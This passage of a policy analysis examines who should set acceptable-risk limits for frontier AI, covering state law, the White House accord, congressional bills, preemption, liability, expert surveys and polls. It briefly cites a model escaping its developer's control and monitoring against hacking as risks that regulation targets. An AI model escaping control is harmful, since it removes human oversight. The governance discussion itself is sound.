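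Keeping two documents is not in itself deceptive, since Anthropic published both. A voluntary policy can include experiments that a company would hesitate to make legally binding. Anthropic also revises its Responsible Scaling Policy often, which would be awkward for a document that the state enforces. But if Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, California probably could not penalize it under SB 53 for failing to follow its legal framework. An auditor hired to check compliance with state law would also start from the compliance document, so it might never report that the company had departed from its stricter policy.

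Legislators could respond by requiring companies to put every safety promise in the legal document, but companies might then make fewer promises. To prevent that, legislators would have to write some of the minimum requirements themselves.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mainly on requests. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Access lets officials test a model but doesn't give them the power to forbid its release.

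On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company promised to have:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and after release, and keep them from hacking other systems;
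2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord sets no limit on risk. The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could satisfy all four terms and still release a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

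The accord has no legal force either, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

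The companies that had already gone furthest had to change little to meet the accord. Anthropic's board and OpenAI's foundation both had safety committees, and Anthropic had agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Having a named board committee could be a bigger change for the other signatories, though a well-informed board may still approve the risk.

Little public action has followed the accord. Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA com apoio de gigantes* (2026) reported that Trump was considering Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar". On 4 October, Trump named Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump also said he was considering a 10-member committee on AI safety. The companies promised to meet regularly and write standards, but do not appear to have published any by early December. The accord says it may make sense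 to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed and welcomed the accord but does not think it is enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is in danger if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments.

The companies' promises could acquire some legal force indirectly. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive the public, so a developer that announced an independent audit and never had one might be breaking the law. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency is not publicly known to have brought any charges as a result. Its powers suit cases where a company misled people about a danger or treated them unfairly, but they do not let it decide how much danger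 is acceptable when a company has described the danger honestly.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and addresses risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, which Obernolte has not endorsed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

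Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his essay of 30 November. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have a separate draft bill.

| Proposal | How it would control risk | Who could stop a model | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | No such power reported | States could not add duties for developers in those areas |
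| Trahan's revision | The same, with more reporting and audits of AI self-improvement | No such power reported | Only weaker laws would give way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Required tests, published safety plans, outside reviews | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents would give way |
| Amodei's November principles | Tests by an agency or licensed evaluators, and limits on models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | A government agency | States could go further in most areas |

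Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes it as AI "too powerful for humans to control". With such a ban, Congress would set the limit itself, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model was too powerful to control, ideally before anyone built it.

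### How Anthropic's draft would stop a model

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft of the bill. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department.

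Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

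The two figures specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely, so they are not a complete risk threshold. The release in the earlier worked example had a 0.5% chance of causing $1tn in damage, which is far above $1bn. A judge would have to decide whether 0.5% is enough to make the risk "foreseeable", a value judgement that Congress had avoided. One judge might stop a model at 0.5%, and another only at 20%.

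A court offers some protection against misuse of this power. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models but asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An administration that could suspend any model by decree might do so to punish a company it disliked. A judge would require evidence and let the developer respond to it.

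The protection has drawbacks. A developer may need no permission to release a model, so the government has to learn of the danger, prepare a case and persuade a court while people are already using it. The evaluator's 72 hours would add to that delay. The bill would also rely on the commerce secretary to ask a judge to act. If the secretary declined, neither the FTC nor any other federal agency could ask instead.

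### Where the draft and Amodei's essay differ

Amodei's November principles would give the government much more power than the draft would. The draft covers release and use, while the principles would also let the government block a training run inside a company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter on the technology industry, calls this "something close to a license to train", because an agency could act even without an imminent threat if a model's abilities had passed a threshold without matching safeguards.

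The essay also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Baker Botts does not mention any such wait in the draft. The draft's three grounds for blocking a model also do not include automated AI research, one of the four risks Amodei listed in June.

In September, Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use to research new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds administered by a qualified agency, because they reward companies that improve their safeguards. Such a system would work much like OpenAI's framework, except that a public body would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The principles do not specify the thresholds or how much risk should remain after the safeguards are in place.

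The timing may offer an innocent explanation for the differences. The draft builds on a framework from June, when Republicans controlled Congress, and Amodei wrote the essay after they had lost their majorities. Anthropic may have changed its mind or decided that it could ask for more. Still, members of Congress who want to know what Anthropic would accept have two versions to go by: the essay, in which a government agency can stop training, and the draft bill, in which the Commerce Department must go to a judge. The version the company's lobbyists support next year will be the clearest evidence of its position.

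### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. If Congress required developers to have an audit every two years, Illinois could still require annual audits under a floor, but developers could ignore that state requirement under a ceiling.

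The technology industry would like one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is weaker for frontier models, since the state laws mainly apply to a few very large companies. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions.

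State lawmakers reply that Congress has not given them a federal rule to rely on. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later House discussion draft proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed it in a letter. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can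 preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, though a court might find that one conflicts with existing federal law.

Pressure can stop or weaken state AI legislation without a court ruling. Fiefia's own bill in Utah, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Colorado also replaced its AI law with a narrower, milder one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

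Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft differ on preemption too. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", while the company's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The effect on safety would depend on how the federal rules compared with the ones they replaced. Trahan's version would avoid the problem by preserving state laws more protective than hers, but someone would have to decide which laws qualify. If one state required more audits and another required faster incident reports, a court might find it hard to say which was stricter than the federal rule.

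A federal law barring stricter state rules would be easier to defend if Congress also gave a federal agency the power to block a model, since fifty different rules for blocking the same model could be unworkable. If the law covered only disclosure and audits, it would remove the states' requirements without setting a federal limit on risk.

### Limits that courts set after the harm

If no one sets a limit on risk in advance, a court may have to decide afterwards whether a developer took too much. Tort law lets people sue someone whose wrongful conduct injured them. In most cases the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

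Judge Learned Hand gave a famous version of the test in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose better filters would reduce the chance of a $100bn attack from 1% to 0.5%. They would prevent $500m of harm on average, so a developer would be careless if it refused to buy them for $200m, but not if they cost $600m.

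The second result shows that this test sets no upper limit on risk. The developer could go ahead with a 1% chance of a $100bn attack because reducing that risk was too expensive. Britain's nuclear rules also compare costs and benefits, but only for risks below an upper limit. A jury could in principle find that releasing the model at all was careless, but it would have to weigh all the model's benefits against the harm, with the victims present in the courtroom.

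Courts have an advantage over a legislature because they do not need to predict every danger. They can look at what the company knew, what it tested and what its competitors were doing. A victim's lawyer might cite the White House accord as evidence of what careful companies do. A state audit could also be evidence. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The audit might help a company that had fixed the problems the auditor found and hurt one that had ignored them.

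Amodei opposes any rule that would shield a company from liability because it complied with AI legislation. That is the right position if the legislation mostly requires paperwork. Under such a rule, a developer could publish a weak framework, follow it perfectly and claim to have met its duty to the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a developer's policy blueprint, similarly concluded that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would give the other obligations consequences. But the blueprint stated this only as a principle and left the government to turn it into a workable standard.

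Some companies could not pay for a very large disaster, and victims may also be unable to prove their case. If a terrorist used several models and some published research, a family might never be able to show which one made the attack possible. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone is not enough. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, but the usual remedy is compensation, which does little for people who have died.

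### When elected leaders accept the risk

The case for letting public institutions decide assumes that they will want to set a limit. In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported. He mainly argues that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up.

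This is awkward for anyone who thinks that voters' representatives should decide, because Trump, unlike Amodei, won an election. Trump may also be right about some of the benefits. A company can be too cautious, as the first worked example showed, so an elected leader who accepts more risk than a company wants is not necessarily wrong.

Trump has declined to set any limit, which leaves the decision with the companies. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, his administration has published no figure for the risk it considers acceptable, so voters cannot tell whether he would tolerate a 0.1% or a 5% chance of disaster. Developers can still be more careful than the law requires, as Anthropic was when it delayed its next model.

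The administration has other interests in the industry. In November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord and then resigned in a scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department, which under Anthropic's draft would decide whether to go to court, had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the argument that safety rules must stay light so that China does not catch up.

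Developers' calls for regulation also deserve some suspicion, because a company can safely call for strict rules if it expects the president to veto them. Its detailed positions on preemption, liability and the power to block training are better evidence of what it wants.

### What the November elections changed

Voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress on 3 November. According to Lau and colleagues, the party will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But data centres raise questions about electricity bills and land as well as safety, so the result is not a vote for any particular limit.

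The new Democratic majorities cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. If every Democrat voted to override, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Some Republicans might join them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, which would give her more control over the text, but she could lose Republican votes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to authorize the government to halt the use of catastrophically risky models.

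Democrats have not settled how to organize the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader against a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

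Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Committees under Democratic control will be able to demand documents and testimony, and Democrats have said they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The committees could make the companies account for decisions they have so far explained mostly in their own blog posts, for example by asking OpenAI's safety committee why it let Astra go ahead, or Anthropic why its draft bill lets Commerce act only through a judge.

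The states may move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law against AI companies, as California has done, whatever happens in Washington. In Utah, Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary four months after the White House came out against his bill, and he plans to introduce it again.

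## What experts and the public say about who should set the limits

In surveys, most experts and most members of the public who hold a view oppose letting AI developers decide on their own how much risk is acceptable. They agree less on who should decide instead. Voters in the November 2026 elections had no way to say who should decide or how much risk they would accept.

### A survey of 166 experts

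Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts from mid-September to mid-October 2024, asking how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

Invitations to the survey went to 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, who come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, many of them widely cited. In all, 166 people took part. Every question was optional, and about 127 answered the one on who should set thresholds.

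Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
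| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues conclude that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but the surveyed experts rejected companies far more firmly. Their score for companies alone was about midway between "somewhat disagree" and "strongly disagree", while their score for governments alone was closer to neutral than to "somewhat disagree". They also disliked letting companies decide until governments are ready, which is roughly what has happened in the United States.

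The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of all 98 statements. The experts also agreed that companies may play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

The wording may partly explain the resistance to governments. The statement was that governments should "solely" set thresholds, so someone who wanted a regulator to decide after consulting everyone else might well have disagreed with it. The result is therefore weak evidence against Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate choice.

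The panel was popular partly because its description left hard questions open, such as who would appoint the members and what would happen if they could not agree. In other answers, the experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold (1.56), preferably through accredited third parties (1.28), and government authorities to be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). A panel would need legal backing to meet the enforcement condition.

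Experts were less keen on input from the public, which they scored 0.66, than on input from academic institutions (1.43) or the people most affected (1.04). Some warned that ordinary people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. People need that knowledge to estimate a risk, but not to judge whether it is acceptable.

### Where the experts disagreed

Experts disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. Private-sector respondents mostly opposed using such thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Private-sector respondents also showed less support for telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so these comparisons are rough.

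The experts did not agree on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. They only mildly supported setting the threshold by asking experts, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits. They were neutral about basing it on the risks people accept in daily life, which is close to how Britain's nuclear regulator chose its limits. But they supported Britain's combination of two limits with a duty to keep reducing risks that fall between them.

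These results do not show what AI experts in general believe. The researchers did not draw a random sample, and two-thirds of the respondents who gave their country live in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. The researchers also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have led respondents to assume that they are. The survey was not fully independent of earlier work, because Jonas Schuett had co-written the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and that paper's third author, Markus Anderljung, was a respondent. The answers also predate the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

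### The OECD consultation and the Paris summit

Alongside the survey, the OECD held a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions on its website that anyone could answer. Only 45 people responded, including prominent specialists such as Yoshua Bengio, who also took part in the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed using expert assessment to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. Some argued that involving many groups would help prevent regulatory capture.

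At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together developers, the EU AI Office and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise number can hide. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to keep discussing the limits together. Some participants objected that AI is too new for numerical limits, but others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

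The meeting took no vote. Being consulted gives people much less power than making the decision, because developers could hold such discussions every year and still set every limit themselves.

### What the public says about who should decide

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% of likely US voters preferred that the federal government "set clear safety standards for the most advanced AI models" and check whether companies met them. The alternative offered, in which companies would write their own standards and judge their own compliance, drew 24%. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose the government option. The institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026.

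A week later, the polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 US adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Of these, 49% agreed that in safety disputes "the government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", while 15% would give the final say to companies because companies understand the technology better.

| Question | Government | Company | Not sure or no opinion |
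|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead on safety standards? (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight) | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Whom do you trust more to determine whether a particular model is safe? (Verasight) | 30% | 14% | 56% |

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the last question was about a new model over which Anthropic and the US government were in dispute at the time. More than half of respondents said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, but far fewer were unsure who should generally have the final say. People can reasonably hold a view on who should decide without knowing whether a particular model is dangerous.

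Neither pollster offered a middle option in these questions, such as the mixed panel that the experts preferred, but *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that did. In March and April 2025, the research organization RAND asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a form of oversight, more than half chose either a partnership between several countries or one between government and business, even though 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. However, the question was about running the systems, and a person might want one body to run them and another to set the limits.

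Many Americans seem to want their government to set the rules but doubt that it will do so well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and below the average of 54%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal between the parties, with Democrats more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI in February 2026. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's poll four months later, 67% of Democrats preferred government-led standards, compared with 61% of Republicans. Some Democrats may want a public body to have the power even though they dislike the president who would currently control it.

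In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, a median of 53% of respondents trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

### Worry about AI and the effect of wording

Polls often measure worry about AI, which doesn't show whom people want in charge. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, but voters were divided over who should oversee it. Men and voters over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor its own products.

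Gallup came closer to the question of acceptable risk by asking about a trade-off. It found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the reverse. This suggests that most people would give up some speed for safety, but it doesn't show how much speed they would give up or what chance of a disaster they would accept.

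Poll results on AI regulation can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI varied much more, depending on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards.

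Omitting a "not sure" option also affects survey results. In the Verasight survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but only 49% wanted it to have the final say in disputes. The blocking question had no "not sure" option and did not specify how large the risk had to be.

The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so its 4.2-point margin of error probably understates the uncertainty. The 38-point lead for government over companies would hold even if the error were considerably larger, but the gap of a few points between the parties might not.

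### Citizens who heard the evidence first

A citizens' assembly gives a small group, chosen by lot to resemble the population, time to hear experts and discuss a question, whereas most poll respondents answer within seconds about a subject they may never have considered. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland took part and produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents. The assembly's starting question was what role society wants AI to play, which is much broader than how much risk a frontier model may pose.

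A Deliberative Poll helps researchers measure how discussion changes opinions. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer again. A control group answers without the discussion, so researchers can distinguish the effect of the discussion from that of outside events such as news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 more from Colorado, and control groups. The poll dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of opinion on catastrophic risk.

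*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because this requires reflection on values more than technical diagnosis. For example, an assembly might decide what yearly chance of an AI attack that kills 1,000 people would be tolerable in return for certain benefits. A regulator could then use that limit to set capability thresholds.

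In 2019 the French government convened the best-known recent citizens' assembly, asking 150 people how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. The government had set the target itself, and the citizens proposed measures to meet it. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but his government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. Officials could ignore an assembly on AI just as easily unless a law required them to adopt its limit or explain publicly why they had not.

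### What opinions can justify

The best argument for consulting the public is consent. People have a claim to help decide whether a developer may expose them to a risk of death, even if they know little about computing. Sargent and colleagues add the practical reason that people may resist even well-designed oversight if they distrust the institution in charge.

A poll result is a weak form of consent, though. If 62% of likely US voters want their government to set the standards, the other 38% have not agreed to it, and neither has anyone in India or Brazil. Even those who want the government to set a limit may not accept the one it chooses.

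Polls are even less suited to choosing the limit itself, because people find very small probabilities hard to judge. Suppose an AI disaster that would kill everyone in the United States has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A pollster could truthfully describe this as a 99.99% chance of safety each year, a 1% chance of disaster over a century, or an average of 34,000 deaths a year. Many people would probably accept the risk under the first description but not the last. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice as high.

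An assembly could reduce this problem by presenting the same risk in several ways and letting members notice when their answers conflict. But its members would not be accountable for the limit they chose. If a regulator sets a limit and a disaster follows, legislators can question its officials and a court may review what they did. The 1,007 poll respondents are anonymous and hold no post from which they could be dismissed, and an assembly disbands when its work is done. A regulator that adopted a limit from either group would therefore still have to defend it as its own.
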